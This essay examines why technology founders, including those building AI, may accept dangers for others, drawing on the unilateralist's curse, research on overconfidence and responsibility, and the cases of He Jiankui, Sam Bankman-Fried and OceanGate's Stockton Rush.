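Bostrom and colleagues propose a *principle of conformity*: people who could act alone should make themselves less likely to do so, by enough to cancel the unilateralist's curse. Bostrom and colleagues describe several ways to do this.

People who disagree can begin by sharing their evidence and reasoning. This may settle the disagreement, but they can't do it if they don't know who else could act, and it is dangerous if the information itself could cause harm. They may still disagree after hearing everything.

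Someone who cannot consult the others can still allow for the curse by requiring a higher estimate before acting. In one version of the model, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that two people should each act only if their estimate is above 0.54, and four people only if it is above 1. If the five people in the earlier example used a threshold of 1, the chance of a wrongful act would fall from 58% to 11%. Little would be lost if the act were really worth 1, because at least one of them would still do it 97% of the time. In practice, few people could work out the right threshold, because they can't put a single number on the value of an act or on the size of their likely error.

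In a third approach, people keep their own beliefs but let the group decide what to do, which the paper describes as "comply in action, defy in thought". They can follow existing laws and customs, or hold a majority vote. If the five people voted, the harmful act would win a majority only 3% of the time. Even letting the tallest person decide would reduce the risk to 16%, because only that person's mistake could cause harm. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety together.

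Limiting a vote to those capable of acting leaves out most of the people the act would affect. It also leaves out anyone who could have acquired the capability but chose not to because they thought it was a bad idea. A vote among the heads of AI companies would have this flaw, since people who thought it wrong to build advanced AI are unlikely to be running one.

Deferring to the group can also block good acts. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was. Most other officials with access to the papers presumably thought leaking them would be wrong, so a vote among those officials would have kept them secret. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay critical of the principle of conformity, stresses Bostrom and colleagues' concession that history does not clearly support the principle. But that concession is weaker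 than the claim in the essay's title. Bostrom and colleagues say it is not at all clear that conformity would have made history better, and add that people may remember lone dissenters who turned out right more readily than those who did damage.

They also argue that the curse can exist even if acting alone has done more good than harm so far. Scholars in past centuries were probably too deferential to authority, and the curse may have partly offset this. Scientists now win prizes for being original and being first, so there may be much less deference to offset. The same is presumably true of technology founders, whose investors reward them for doing what others would not.

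The curse can also work in reverse, when a plan needs everyone's cooperation. An agreement among AI companies to slow down might fail because the company most sceptical of the danger refuses to join. If that company followed the majority, it would slow down too.

### He Jiankui's gene-edited babies

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biotechnology entrepreneur and researcher in Shenzhen, China, announced that he had created the first babies from gene-edited embryos. He had used CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place, to disable CCR5, a gene that makes a protein HIV uses to enter cells. He recruited couples in which the father had HIV, and said he aimed to protect their children from it. According to *Biotechnological challenges*, an article on the scope of genome editing, he modified the embryos of seven couples, and one couple had twin girls.

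He seems to have believed that the procedure was simple and reasonably safe. *Lessons Learned From Failures and Success Stories of HIV Breakthroughs* recounts that he called it "the simplest gene surgery" in a video and pointed out that 100 million people naturally have a variation that disables CCR5. He had first edited mice and monkeys, which were healthy at birth. He also injected the embryos twice to reduce the chance that the children would have a mixture of edited and unedited cells. These precautions suggest that he cared about not harming the children, though they don't show that his judgement was good.

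Other scientists objected to the experiment's danger, ethics and purpose. *Biotechnological challenges* reports that some, including Feng Zhang, who co-invented the editing technique, called for a worldwide moratorium on editing human embryos until it met safety conditions. The article adds that nobody taking part could have agreed to unpredictable risks. *Getting serious about the challenge of regulating germline gene therapy* reports that HIV experts immediately replied that existing techniques prevent fathers from passing on the virus. The editing therefore exposed the girls to unknown risks for very little gain. *Making sense of it all*, an ethical study of the case, says the purpose was to give them an advantage rather than to save them from an imminent danger.

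He Jiankui had also received warnings. The organisers of the first international summit on human gene editing declared in 2015 that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with edited embryos before scientists had resolved the safety problems and society broadly agreed. Matthew Porteus, a Stanford scientist, later told reporters that He Jiankui had described the plan to him early in 2018, and that Porteus had called it reckless. *Addressing Conflicts of Interest and Conflicts of Commitment in Public Advocacy* lists the support He Jiankui had from individual scientists, and from political and scientific institutions, among the facts that remain uncertain.

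Many laboratories could have attempted the same thing. CRISPR had been available since 2012, and a Chinese team led by Junjiu Huang reported in 2015 that it had edited human zygotes (newly fertilised eggs), as *He Jiankui´s gene‐editing experiment and the non‐identity problem* recounts. Huang's team did not try to start a pregnancy. This is close to what the model describes, because many people could have acted, nearly all of them held back, and the one who went ahead had a much higher opinion of the idea than his colleagues did.

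The case also suggests that the model should let the typical size of errors vary from person to person, instead of giving everyone the same one. Wang and Yang (2019), in *Gene-edited babies*, concluded from He's presentation that he lacked the necessary understanding of genetics and gene editing. In the earlier example, a person whose errors have a standard deviation of 1 acts wrongly 16% of the time. A person who is no more optimistic on average, but whose errors have a standard deviation of 3, acts wrongly 37% of the time. When anyone can act alone, the person who does is therefore likely to have worse judgement than the rest, as well as a more favourable opinion of the act.

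But He Jiankui's case isn't a pure example of the unilateralist's curse, because the model assumes that people care only about the common good. He was an entrepreneur who stood to become famous, and his financial connections to companies remain unclear. A Chinese court also convicted him and two associates in December 2019 of practising medicine illegally, so his decision wasn't just an honest misjudgement. Nearly everyone else followed an existing norm against acting alone, but one person's refusal was enough to make it fail, which is a weakness of every remedy that depends on voluntary restraint.

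### Entrepreneurs' confidence in their skill

Most research on founders' confidence concerns ordinary businesses, where the main danger is that the owner will lose money. In *Entrepreneurs’ Perceived Chances for Success*, Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg (1988) asked 2,994 Americans who had recently started or acquired a business for the odds that it would succeed and the odds for "any business like yours". On average, they gave their own business 8.1 chances in 10 and similar businesses 5.9. A third were certain they would succeed, and 81% put their own odds at 7 in 10 or better, while only 39% rated similar businesses that highly. Overall, 68% rated their own chances above those of their peers and 5% rated them below.

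The owners' optimism had almost nothing to do with how well prepared they were. Cooper and colleagues examined nine factors that earlier research had linked to success, including education, experience, partners and starting capital. Together, these factors explained about 1% of the variation in owners' estimates of their own chances of success.

The error in the absolute estimates is harder to measure. Cooper and colleagues compared them with studies in which at least half of businesses closed or changed hands within five years. But an owner may sell a successful business or close it to retire. Hogarth and Karelaia's *Entrepreneurial Success and Failure* cites later research in which about half of firms closed within four years, but owners considered only two-thirds of these closures failures. That makes the failure rate about one in three, so an average estimate of 81% is too high but not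 absurd. The comparison with peers is stronger evidence of overconfidence, since a representative group of businesses can't on average do better than similar businesses.

The owners answered after committing themselves, typically a year into the business. People tend to find an option more attractive once they have chosen it, so the decision may have caused the optimism rather than resulted from it. If so, a founder's estimate of danger deserves more trust when it was made before building began. Confidence that grows after the decision may also encourage escalation of commitment, in which people put more into a failing course of action because they chose it themselves.

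Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo, in *Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (1999), tested whether confidence leads people to enter contests they will lose. Players started each round with $10 and decided privately whether to enter a market with room for a set number of players, from two to eight. The top-ranked entrants shared $50, and those who ranked too low lost their $10. If the market had room for two and seven people entered, the five losers' combined loss of $50 cancelled out the winners' gains. In some rounds the ranking was random, and in others it depended on players' scores on puzzles or a quiz.

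More players entered when the ranking depended on skill. They predicted the number of entrants quite accurately, so they did not enter because they expected few competitors. The increase was largest among people who had volunteered knowing that skill would affect their pay. They seem to have forgotten that everyone else in the room had volunteered for the same reason. Camerer and Lovallo call this *reference group neglect*. A founder could make the same mistake by noticing that they care more about safety than most people do, but overlooking that rival founders may also care unusually strongly.

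However, six of the eight original sessions contained only men, and the result did not hold up when Danková and Servátka repeated the experiment with 59 men and 59 women (*Gender Robustness of Overconfidence and Excess Entry*, 2019). They found only very weak evidence of extra entry when the ranking depended on skill, and people who had volunteered for a test of skill entered less often. The women who volunteered did worse than the men on a quiz about sports and current events, and sensibly stayed out more often. In a second experiment, which used an addition task, neither effect appeared.

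Hogarth and Karelaia make the more basic objection that too many people can enter a market even when people are not overconfident on average. Suppose only 16% of people have the skill to succeed. People's estimates of their own skill are right on average but only moderately accurate (a correlation of 0.5 with their true skill), and they enter if they think they are in the top 16%. About 61% of entrants will then fail. An equal number of people who would have succeeded stay out, but nobody notices them because they never start a business. Even if everyone underrates their own skill by half a standard deviation, about half of entrants still fail.

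They make the same point about Camerer and Lovallo's result. Players who have some idea of how good they are at quizzes have a reason to enter a quiz round that they don't have when the ranking is random. Entering based on imperfect information isn't necessarily overconfident.

### Founders who run large companies

*Are founder CEOs more overconfident than professional CEOs?* (Lee, Hwang and Chen, 2017) compared founder chief executives with hired ones at large American firms from 2008 to 2012. The founders used fewer negative words on Twitter and in calls with investors, and were more likely to issue earnings forecasts that proved too high. They also tended to hold on to stock options they could have cashed in at a profit, which suggests they thought their company's shares were undervalued.

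Earnings forecasts are the best of these four measures because they can be compared with actual earnings. A founder may use cheerful language to impress investors, and may keep options out of loyalty or a wish for control. In *What Is CEO Overconfidence?*, Kaplan, Sorensen and Zakolyukina (2020) compared the options measure with detailed assessments of executives' personalities. Executives who held their options too long had many of the traits associated with overconfidence, but they also tended to score lower on general ability, so the measure may partly reflect poor financial decisions.

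Overconfidence could make founders take more risk. *Does Founder CEO Status Affect Firm Risk Taking?* reports, from a large survey in China, that founders took more risks than hired chief executives, and attributes the difference to overconfidence. But founders who still lead a big company are unusual, because investors have replaced many of the others. Their early gambles also succeeded, which may have taught them to expect more success. The study also concerns risks to the company, whose losses fall largely on investors and employees. It doesn't show whether a founder who is too optimistic about earnings also underestimates the chance of killing people outside the company.

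### At most one founder can be the safest

We can check whether AI founders' beliefs about their companies' safety are consistent with one another, even though public evidence cannot settle which company is the safest. If four founders each think their own company is the safest, at least three of them are wrong. Each must also think their company is safer than each of the other three. At most six of these twelve comparisons can be true, because the two founders in every pair contradict each other.

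This test doesn't show which founders are wrong, and it applies only when they are comparing the same thing at the same time. A founder who is wrong about being the safest may still be safer than the rival who would otherwise deploy first. But all four founders may feel equally sure, so their confidence isn't good evidence that any one of them is right. Each would still apply the saviour premium, and so be more willing to deploy first.

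Selection makes such contradictions likely. In an invented example, many people consider starting an AI laboratory, 16% of them would run a safer one than the existing companies, and each judges their own case with the moderate accuracy of the entrepreneurs above. If only those who think they would be safer go ahead, about 61% of them are mistaken, even though the people who considered it were right on average. Whatever the exact numbers, those who found laboratories in order to be safer will tend to overrate how safe they are, unless people can judge their own safety perfectly.

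Research on overconfidence does not imply that founders always think they are better than their rivals. Hogarth and Karelaia describe three meanings of the word that the psychologists Don Moore and Paul Healy distinguished in 2008. *Overestimation* is expecting to perform better than one does, *overplacement* is ranking oneself too high relative to other people, and *overprecision* is being too sure that an estimate is accurate. People tend to overestimate their performance on hard tasks, but they often rank themselves below average on unfamiliar ones, such as juggling. *Overconfidence*, an online guide to the research, describes an experiment by Moore and colleagues in which too many people entered markets that looked easy and too few entered markets that looked hard.

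Keeping advanced AI under control is a hard task that nobody has done before. On this evidence, founders are likely to overestimate their chance of succeeding, but not necessarily to rank themselves above their rivals. Those who do rank themselves higher may be judging their intentions more than their engineering. People can easily believe their intentions are better than a rival's, because they know their own good intentions directly but have to guess at anyone else's.

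### Whether good deeds license bad ones

Founders have often done good deeds, such as setting up a non-profit or pledging their wealth to charity. According to the theory of *moral licensing*, people feel freer to act badly after they have acted well. If the theory is true, a founder who has given up a fortune might feel entitled to expose others to more danger.

The best-known experiments come from Benoît Monin and Dale Miller's *Moral Credentials and the Expression of Prejudice* (2001). In one, participants chose a candidate for a job. For some, the strongest candidate was a woman or a Black man, so the obvious choice also gave them evidence that they were not prejudiced. These participants were then more willing than others to say that a second job would better suit a man or a white person.

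*A Meta-Analytic Review of Moral Licensing* (Irene Blanken, Niels van de Ven and Marcel Zeelenberg, 2015) combined 91 studies and found that people who had first done a good deed later behaved worse than people who had not, by an average of 0.31 standard deviations. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who had done the good deed would behave worse about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if licensing did not exist.

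But an average of published studies can be misleading if journals mostly publish positive results. Suppose licensing does not exist, and many researchers test for it with 40 people in each group. A few will find a statistically significant effect in the expected direction by chance. If only those few publish, the published effect will average about half a standard deviation. As with the unilateralist's curse, selection produces the error even though everyone is honest. Later analyses that tried to correct for publication bias put the effect of licensing between roughly zero and 0.2 standard deviations, depending on the method.

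New experiments have not supported the moral credential effect. Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Licensing via Credentials*, repeated Monin and Miller's work as a registered report, in which a journal or review body approves the plan before data collection and so can't reject the study for an unwelcome result. Chambers (2024) recommended the finished study and stated its conclusion in the title, *No reliable evidence of a 'moral credential' effect*. Other large replications have also failed.

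Moral licensing is a poor explanation of founders' risk-taking. Studies haven't ruled it out, because most gave people a minor chance to look good and then measured a small choice soon afterwards. No one has tested whether years of sacrifice lead a person to accept more danger on behalf of others. A record of good deeds might instead make a founder more careful, in order to live up to it. Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded FTX and promised to give most of his money away, isn't a clear case of licensing, because the promise and the fraud could both have come from the same willingness to gamble for a large return.

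### Moral conviction

Other research examines the belief that an aim is morally right, whatever the person has done before. The psychologist Linda Skitka studies *moral convictions*, views that people hold as matters of right and wrong and not merely as preferences. For example, someone who thinks it would be wrong not to speed up medical research has a moral conviction, while someone who cares just as strongly about speeding it up but only thinks it would be useful does not.

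In *Moral Conviction* (2005), Skitka, Christopher Bauman and Edward Sargis asked people how much their position on an issue was a moral conviction, and separately how strong, certain and important it was. People with stronger moral convictions wanted more distance from those who disagreed with them, even after the researchers controlled for the strength of their views. Groups discussing issues of moral conviction were also less cooperative and found it harder to agree on a procedure for settling them. This might help explain why founders who share a fear of AI so often split over how to build it, though personal rivalry would also explain it.

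Moral conviction also affects how people respond to authority. In *Limits on Legitimacy* (2009), Skitka, Bauman and Brad Lytle surveyed Americans before and after the Supreme Court ruled on whether Oregon could allow doctors to help terminally ill patients die. Those with stronger moral convictions about the issue trusted the court less to decide it, and were less willing to accept a ruling they disagreed with. A founder who sees building a technology as a moral duty may likewise resist a board or regulator that orders them to stop, and feel justified in doing so.

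The surveys measured convictions that people already had, so they cannot prove that conviction caused the distrust. Respondents also were not asked to impose a danger on other people. A founder convinced that it is wrong to endanger people without their consent might stop before being ordered to.

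## How responsibility for others changes the risks people take

Founders who describe building a technology as a duty usually claim to feel responsible for other people. That feeling can make them more or less careful, depending on what they feel responsible for. Founders who feel responsible for the people a technology might harm have a reason to avoid danger, but those who feel responsible for making the project succeed can have a reason to accept more danger. Founders can also feel responsible for having chosen the project, and so find it hard to admit that the choice was wrong.

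Psychologists and economists have studied these feelings separately, mostly by asking people to gamble small sums or make imaginary decisions, because experimenters cannot let volunteers put large numbers of people in danger. The results are so far removed from a founder's situation that they are better evidence of whether responsibility makes people more or less cautious than of how much it would change a founder's behaviour.

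### Choosing for a partner

In *The Role of Responsibility in Strategic Risk-Taking*, Charness and Jackson (2007) had 96 people play the stag hunt, a game in which two players each choose Stag or Hare without knowing the other's choice. Choosing Hare always earns 8 points, while choosing Stag earns 9 if the other player also chooses it and 1 if not. Stag is the risky choice, and it earns more on average than Hare only if the other player is more than 87.5% likely to choose Stag too.

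Everyone played 15 rounds for themselves. In another 15 rounds, half of them also played on behalf of a silent, anonymous partner, who received the same payoff as they did. People chose Stag, the riskier option, 61.2% of the time when playing for themselves and 43.9% of the time when they had a partner. But of the 48 people who made decisions in both versions, 32 behaved in much the same way each time. Of the other 16, 14 took less risk when they had a partner.

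Players' caution when they had partners lowered the two sides' combined earnings to an average of 15.81 points a round, from 16.47 when people played for themselves. The caution was also self-fulfilling, because Stag is the better choice only if the other player is likely enough to choose it too. Charness and Jackson's counts imply that when people played for themselves, those who chose Stag found that the other player had done the same 92% of the time, which made Stag the better choice. With partners the figure was 85%, which made Hare better.

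The risk in this game is that the other player won't cooperate, which makes the result less reassuring about AI founders. Pausing AI development resembles choosing Stag, because it works well if everyone pauses but may leave a company that pauses alone worse off. If responsibility makes founders less willing to depend on their rivals, it could make them less willing to pause. The comparison isn't exact, because racing to build AI doesn't guarantee a decent outcome the way choosing Hare does.

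People may also be cautious for reasons other than concern for their partner. Charness and Jackson suggest that people may fear blame, believe that their partner dislikes risk more than they do, or have learned that responsible people are supposed to play safe. *Self-Other Differences in Decision-Making under Risk* develops the first explanation, proposing that people prefer sure gains for others because those others may blame them if a gamble fails.

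In *Anti-social motives explain increased risk aversion for others in decisions from experience* (Olschewski, Dietsch and Ludvig, 2019), participants learned the odds of each option by trying it out, and on average were more cautious for other people than for themselves. This happened only when the risky option had the higher expected value, so the cautious choice left the other person with less money on average. The researchers attribute the caution to anti-social motives.

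### What larger collections of studies find

Marginal Revolution's *We are more risk-averse for other people* (2021) reports a meta-analysis by Pavel Atanasov of 28 results from 18 studies, with 4,784 participants. On average, people were 0.15 standard deviations more cautious when choosing for others than for themselves. The difference was 0.33 when the choice could lead to a loss and about zero when it could lead only to gains. The 0.33 difference is about as large as the average effect in published studies of moral licensing.

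A larger analysis found no overall difference between the risks people take for themselves and for others. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *Do our risk preferences change when we make decisions for others?*, combined 78 results from 49 studies with 7,576 participants. People took more risk for others in decisions about personal relationships and less in medical decisions. With money, whether they took more or less risk for others depended on whether the choice involved gains or losses. Polman and Wu's *Decision making for others involving risk* (2020) also reviewed the research and found a very small average difference of 0.10 standard deviations.

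The disagreement may depend partly on whether the decision-maker shares the outcome. Pahlke, Strasser and Vieider (2015) studied people who were responsible for somebody else's payoff as well as their own. Responsibility made them more cautious when they had an even chance of a gain, but slightly more willing to gamble when they faced losses. In a second experiment, responsibility made people less cautious about a small chance of a gain than about a large one. Most people already tend to play safe with likely gains and gamble on losses and long shots, so responsibility seems to have strengthened those tendencies. Feeling responsible might therefore lead a founder to gamble more if they see AI as a long shot at an enormous good, or as the only way to avoid a rival's victory.

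In Rigoli, Preller and Dolan (2018), people gambled more when choosing for an anonymous person, with no stake of their own, than when choosing for themselves. Some also paid less attention to what the options were worth. In Atanasov's analysis, decision-makers were more cautious when they had a reciprocal relationship with the other person, such as one in which each would choose for the other. A founder has no such relationship with most of the people a transformative technology could harm.

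Most of these studies used students or other members of the public, not people who decide for others at work. *(Almost) No Evidence of Self–Other Differences in Risk Preferences and Cognitive Processing* (Mayiwar, 2025) reports four experiments with 1,337 people in Norway, including financial advisers and managers in local government and a hospital. Participants chose between a safe and a risky plan, either for themselves or for a client or colleague. For example, the advisers considered a pension and the managers considered layoffs. Mayiwar found no consistent difference between choosing for oneself and choosing for someone else in how much risk people took, how carefully they reported thinking or how emotional they felt.

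The choices were hypothetical, and the experiments could easily have missed a difference as small as 0.10. But they should have detected the differences of 0.66 to 0.78 that Polman and Wu found with similar high-stakes scenarios. In all four experiments, people took more risk when Mayiwar described the outcomes as losses rather than gains. The risk a founder accepts may therefore depend more on whether they talk about curing diseases or losing to China than on whether the outcome affects themselves or others.

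Across studies, being responsible for strangers has an average effect close to zero on how much risk people take, so these results give no good reason to expect that it will make someone careful. It may do so in medicine, where doctors also fear lawsuits.

### Responsibility for success

Founders are usually more directly responsible for the success of a project than for the safety of the public. In January 2022, FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried told the economist Tyler Cowen that the world was short of people who could start a project and think, "If this doesn't go great, that's on me" (*Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism*, Conversations with Tyler, 2022). He said such people would not let themselves blame anyone else, and that if they failed, it would mean they hadn't found a way to "route around" their problems.

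Investors and colleagues value this attitude because it keeps founders from giving up or making excuses. But an engineer who says a product is unsafe and a regulator who asks for more tests are also obstacles to the project. A founder who feels a duty to succeed may want to bypass them, and may consider this conscientious. Nothing in the interview shows that Bankman-Fried meant this.

People who want power may be more likely to think about what they could achieve with it than about whom they could harm. *The Attraction of Social Power* (Sassenberg, Ellemers and Scheepers, 2012) found that people were more attracted to power when they thought of it as an opportunity than as a responsibility. *The Burden of Power* (Scholl, Sassenberg and others, 2018) found that people who thought of power as a responsibility had bodily reactions closer to those caused by a threat. If people who feel this burden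 avoid seeking power, founders will tend to be people who feel it less. However, neither study measured how much danger people would impose on others.

### Responsibility for a past decision

Feeling responsible for a past decision can lead people to commit more resources to it after it goes badly, which is called escalation of commitment. Barry Staw demonstrated this in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), in which 240 business students played a company's financial executive. Some first chose which of two divisions should receive $10 million for research and development. The others learned that a previous executive had made this choice. Staw then told each student that the chosen division had since done well or badly, and asked them to divide another $20 million between the two.

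Students who had chosen a division that then did badly gave it about $13 million. Those who had inherited the same bad result gave about $9.4 million, and those whose own choice had done well gave about $9.2 million. More research money may help a struggling division, but that doesn't explain why the first group gave more than the second, since both faced the same bad result. Staw concluded that people were trying to justify their earlier decision.

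Later research has mostly supported the finding. J. Scott Armstrong, Nicole Coviello and Barbara Safranek tested marketing decisions on 365 people in *Escalation Bias* (1993) and found little sign of it. But Dustin Sleesman and colleagues, who combined several decades of studies in *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (2012), found that people tend to commit more to a course of action if they chose it themselves.

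The students' preferences, rather than a need to justify themselves, may explain the effect of responsibility. Students who chose a division presumably thought it was the better one, whereas many of those who inherited the choice would have picked the other. In *Preference-Based Escalation* (2009), Stefan Schulz-Hardt, Birga Thurow-Kröning and Dieter Frey found that this difference largely explained the effect. If they are right, replacing a founder with a loyal deputy would do little good, because the deputy probably prefers the same course. The replacement would need to be someone who might have chosen differently.

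William Saunders, who worked for three years on controlling advanced AI at OpenAI, similarly writes that anyone who has worked hard to build a technology and make it safe is a poor judge of what could go wrong with it, because it is hard to "hold both thoughts in your head". His claim covers safety researchers as well as founders. He offers no experiment to support it, and Staw's students risked a company's money rather than anyone's life.

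Saunders' claim is too strong as a general rule. The builders of the atomic bomb themselves raised and investigated the danger that it might ignite the atmosphere, which outsiders could not have done because they did not know about the project. But they raised it in 1942, before they had built anything. The claim is more plausible for a danger that comes to light after years of work, when admitting it would mean that the work had been a mistake.

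One of his remedies, which fits the research well, is that anyone racing to build a dangerous technology should write down in advance the conditions under which they would stop. Founders who do this can set the limit before they have an investment to defend. They may still reinterpret the conditions later, so it also matters who decides whether the project has met them.

### When having to answer to others helps

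Accountability differs from felt responsibility because someone else judges the decision. Batteux and colleagues cite an experiment by Monique Pollmann, Jan Potters and Stefan Trautmann in which people took more risk when investing for others than for themselves. The difference disappeared when the researchers made participants accountable. Too few studies had tested accountability this way for Batteux and colleagues to include it in their statistical analysis.

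However, accountability does not always improve decisions. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the research in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) and concluded that accountability leads to careful, self-critical thinking only under particular conditions. People have to know before they decide that they will answer for the decision, and they must not know what their audience wants to hear. The audience should also be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care about accuracy and how people reached the decision, not only how it turned out.

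People tend to adopt their audience's views when they know them, but once they have committed themselves, they tend to look for ways to defend what they did. A founder who has to explain an unsafe product to investors after announcing it may therefore become more attached to it. In *Deescalation Strategies* (1992), Itamar Simonson and Staw found that people put less into a failing product when they expected others to judge how they made the decision than when they expected others to judge the result.

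Research on how accountability changes a person's thinking suggests that an outside review of a new AI model would do the most good if it happens before the company has promised to release the model and if the founder cannot predict the reviewers' opinions. But a reviewer with the power to stop a release can protect the public even if the review does not change the founder's thinking. Saunders was uneasy about OpenAI's rules for dangerous models because the chief executive could overrule the group that advised on safety.

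### Altruism and double-or-nothing

Most people become more cautious with money as they get richer, because each extra dollar matters less to them. Someone with $10 million who wins another $10 million can buy a nicer house, but losing the first $10 million would ruin their life. They would be foolish to bet it all on a coin toss. Economists call this caution *risk aversion*. A *risk-neutral* person cares only about the average result, so they are indifferent between keeping the $10 million and tossing the coin for $20 million or nothing.

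An altruist has a better reason to be risk-neutral. If $10 million buys medicine for a thousand patients, the next $10 million may buy it for another thousand, whose lives are worth just as much. Bankman-Fried made this case in a 2022 interview with 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good. He said donors would have to spend at least $100 billion before they risked running out of good uses for money, so an altruist should "be pretty aggressive" in trying to make a fortune.

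He said he had founded FTX by this reasoning. He already owned a successful trading firm, Alameda Research, and was the most optimistic person in the company about starting an exchange, but he put the chance of any success at 20%. Exchanges were earning a few billion dollars a year, so he estimated that a 20% chance of becoming the biggest was worth about $400 million a year. He then lowered the estimate to perhaps $100 million because FTX might succeed without becoming the biggest. Someone who only wanted to be comfortable would have had little reason to try.

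A gamble of this kind is not necessarily reckless. If FTX had failed early and without fraud, its founders would have lost time and its investors money they had knowingly risked. Society benefits when some people start companies that will probably fail. The reasoning becomes dangerous when the stake belongs to other people, or when the gambler keeps betting everything.

Bankman-Fried told Cowen he felt very strongly that someone with his utilitarian views should be risk-neutral about the welfare of society. Cowen then put both problems to him in one question, asking whether he would keep playing, double or nothing, a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of losing the one we have. Bankman-Fried first asked to assume that the second Earth was really additional, and questioned how anyone could know the odds. When Cowen objected that repeated play would end in nonexistence,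 Bankman-Fried replied that it might lead instead to "an enormously valuable existence". He neither plainly said yes nor rejected the game.

Each round multiplies the expected value by 1.02 (a 51% chance of doubling). If we start with one Earth, the results are:

| Rounds | Chance that anything is left | Earths left if every round succeeds | Expected number of Earths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 2 | 1.02 |
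| 5 | 3.5% | 32 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 0.12% | 1,024 | 1.22 |
| 20 | 0.00014% | 1,048,576 | 1.49 |

After ten rounds the expected value is 22% higher, but the chance that anyone is still alive is only about 1 in 840, and all of the gain comes from that one case. A risk-neutral player should still continue, because each round raises the expected value. By contrast, a gambler who values each doubling of their money equally, and can choose how much to bet at the same odds, should stake only 2% of their money each time.

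In the game, the gain V and the loss L are each assumed to be one Earth. The earlier formula for the highest acceptable chance of disaster, V/(V + L), therefore gives a limit of 50%, so a 49% risk is acceptable. Someone who thinks that losing humanity is ten times as bad as creating a second humanity is good would refuse any risk above about 9%. Risk neutrality alone doesn't commit anyone to playing. The player must also accept that the gain and the loss are equally large, and that they may gamble with the lives of people who have not agreed.

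The player also needs to know the odds almost exactly. If the true chance of success were 49% instead of 51%, ten rounds would lower the expected value by 18% instead of raising it by 22%. No founder can estimate a new technology's chance of success to within two percentage points. Since founders tend to be too optimistic, a gamble that looks slightly favourable to them is probably unfavourable.

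The failures from repeated gambling are also easy to overlook. If 840 altruists each staked their entire fortune ten times in a row on a 51% chance of doubling it, we would expect 839 to end up with nothing and one to have 1,024 times the original amount. The survivor would be famous, and people might conclude that bold altruism works. Bankman-Fried partly recognised this, telling the Dwarkesh Podcast that people trying to help the world would be overrepresented among the most successful and "maybe least successful".

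### FTX and the difference between risk and fraud

FTX collapsed in November 2022. A year later, a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy after prosecutors showed that he had taken billions of dollars of FTX customers' deposits for Alameda's use. A judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison. Tsipursky (2022) blamed the collapse on Bankman-Fried's philosophy of risk and called it morally atrocious to accept even one round of Cowen's game.

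Risk neutrality is only a rule for comparing gambles, and it doesn't justify gambling with customers' deposits while telling them the money is safe. A risk-neutral altruist who considered everyone's interests would have to count the customers' losses and the damage to every charity that depended on the money. Fraud is also common among people who have no philosophy of risk, and many of them start by hiding a loss they hope to win back.

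The evidence linking Bankman-Fried's utilitarianism to his conduct concerns his attitude to rules more than his appetite for risk. Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda, testified that he did not think rules such as "don't lie" and "don't steal" fitted with his utilitarianism. She had pleaded guilty and was hoping for a lighter sentence, so she had a reason to help the prosecution. If her account is right, he had rejected the rules that keep a risk-neutral person from gambling with other people's money. His view of risk could still have contributed, since it gave him no reason to stop gambling once he was rich.

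He also may not have thought he was close to ruin. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he said there was a less than 10% chance that he would end up with under $1 billion to give away. He might have been misleading his audience or misjudging the danger, but either would be a different fault from knowingly accepting a 49% chance of disaster. 80,000 Hours later added a note to the interview withdrawing its praise of him.

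### Stockton Rush and sharing the danger

Making reckless founders share the danger may not be enough to prevent accidents. Stockton Rush, the chief executive of OceanGate, shared it voluntarily. He designed and piloted the Titan, a submersible that took paying passengers to the wreck of the Titanic, and he was among the five people aboard who died when it imploded in June 2023. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Coast Guard Marine Board of Investigation releases report on Titan submersible* (2025) announced the results of a two-year investigation into the accident.

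The investigators concluded that the deaths were preventable. According to Michigan Public (2025), they found that Rush had ignored safety warnings, avoided regulations and been negligent. Fox News' *Damning details revealed in OceanGate submersible final report* quotes their finding that he "exerted full control" over the company's operations and engineering decisions. He therefore had the power to make the vessel safer, and a strong personal reason to do so, because he was aboard it himself.

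A founder who shares a danger has a reason to take it seriously, but may still misjudge how large it is. Suppose a pilot will not accept more than a one-in-1,000 chance of dying on a dive. If the pilot thinks the danger is one in 10,000 when it is really one in 20, they will still board. Their presence may persuade passengers to trust the vessel too, although it is good evidence only that the pilot believes the vessel is safe.

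Rush also rejected information that could have protected him. The Jerusalem Post reports that the Titan had no audible alarm because he was completely opposed to installing one. David Lochridge, his director of marine operations, testified that Rush fired him after he raised safety concerns. Lochridge told the hearing that he had known the hull would fail. Hindsight after the implosion could have made him more certain, but there is evidence from the time that the two men disagreed. Aerossurance's *OceanGate Titan* quotes the transcript of their meeting on 19 January 2018, in which Rush said there had to be "some confidence in senior management" and that not everyone at Boeing signs off on its designs.

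Rush was right that a company couldn't build anything if every employee had a veto, but Lochridge was responsible for marine operations, and safety was part of his job. The investigators found that OceanGate had used firings and the threat of them to discourage staff from raising concerns. This kept Rush from learning about dangers that his staff were afraid to report.

Financial pressure made the problem worse. Investigators quoted in The Washington Times (2025) said that senior leaders let financial shortfalls, customer expectations and operational demands take priority over the authority of each dive's director. Jalopnik's *Everything OceanGate Did To Doom Titan Submersible Outlined In 335-Page Coast Guard* reports that the company saved money in 2023 by storing the Titan outdoors without protection, and that the investigators linked its financial pressures to greater risk to the hull.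 Rush may also have been becoming more committed to a design he had chosen, but this evidence is not enough to distinguish that motive from a shortage of cash.

The passengers bought tickets, so they had more choice than the people who lived near Compton's reactor. The tickets cost $250,000, according to *OceanGate's Titan sub implosion was preventable* (Bahgat, 2025). But the investigators accused Rush of systematically misrepresenting the company's compliance with safety standards, and people who board because of false assurances have not really consented to the danger.

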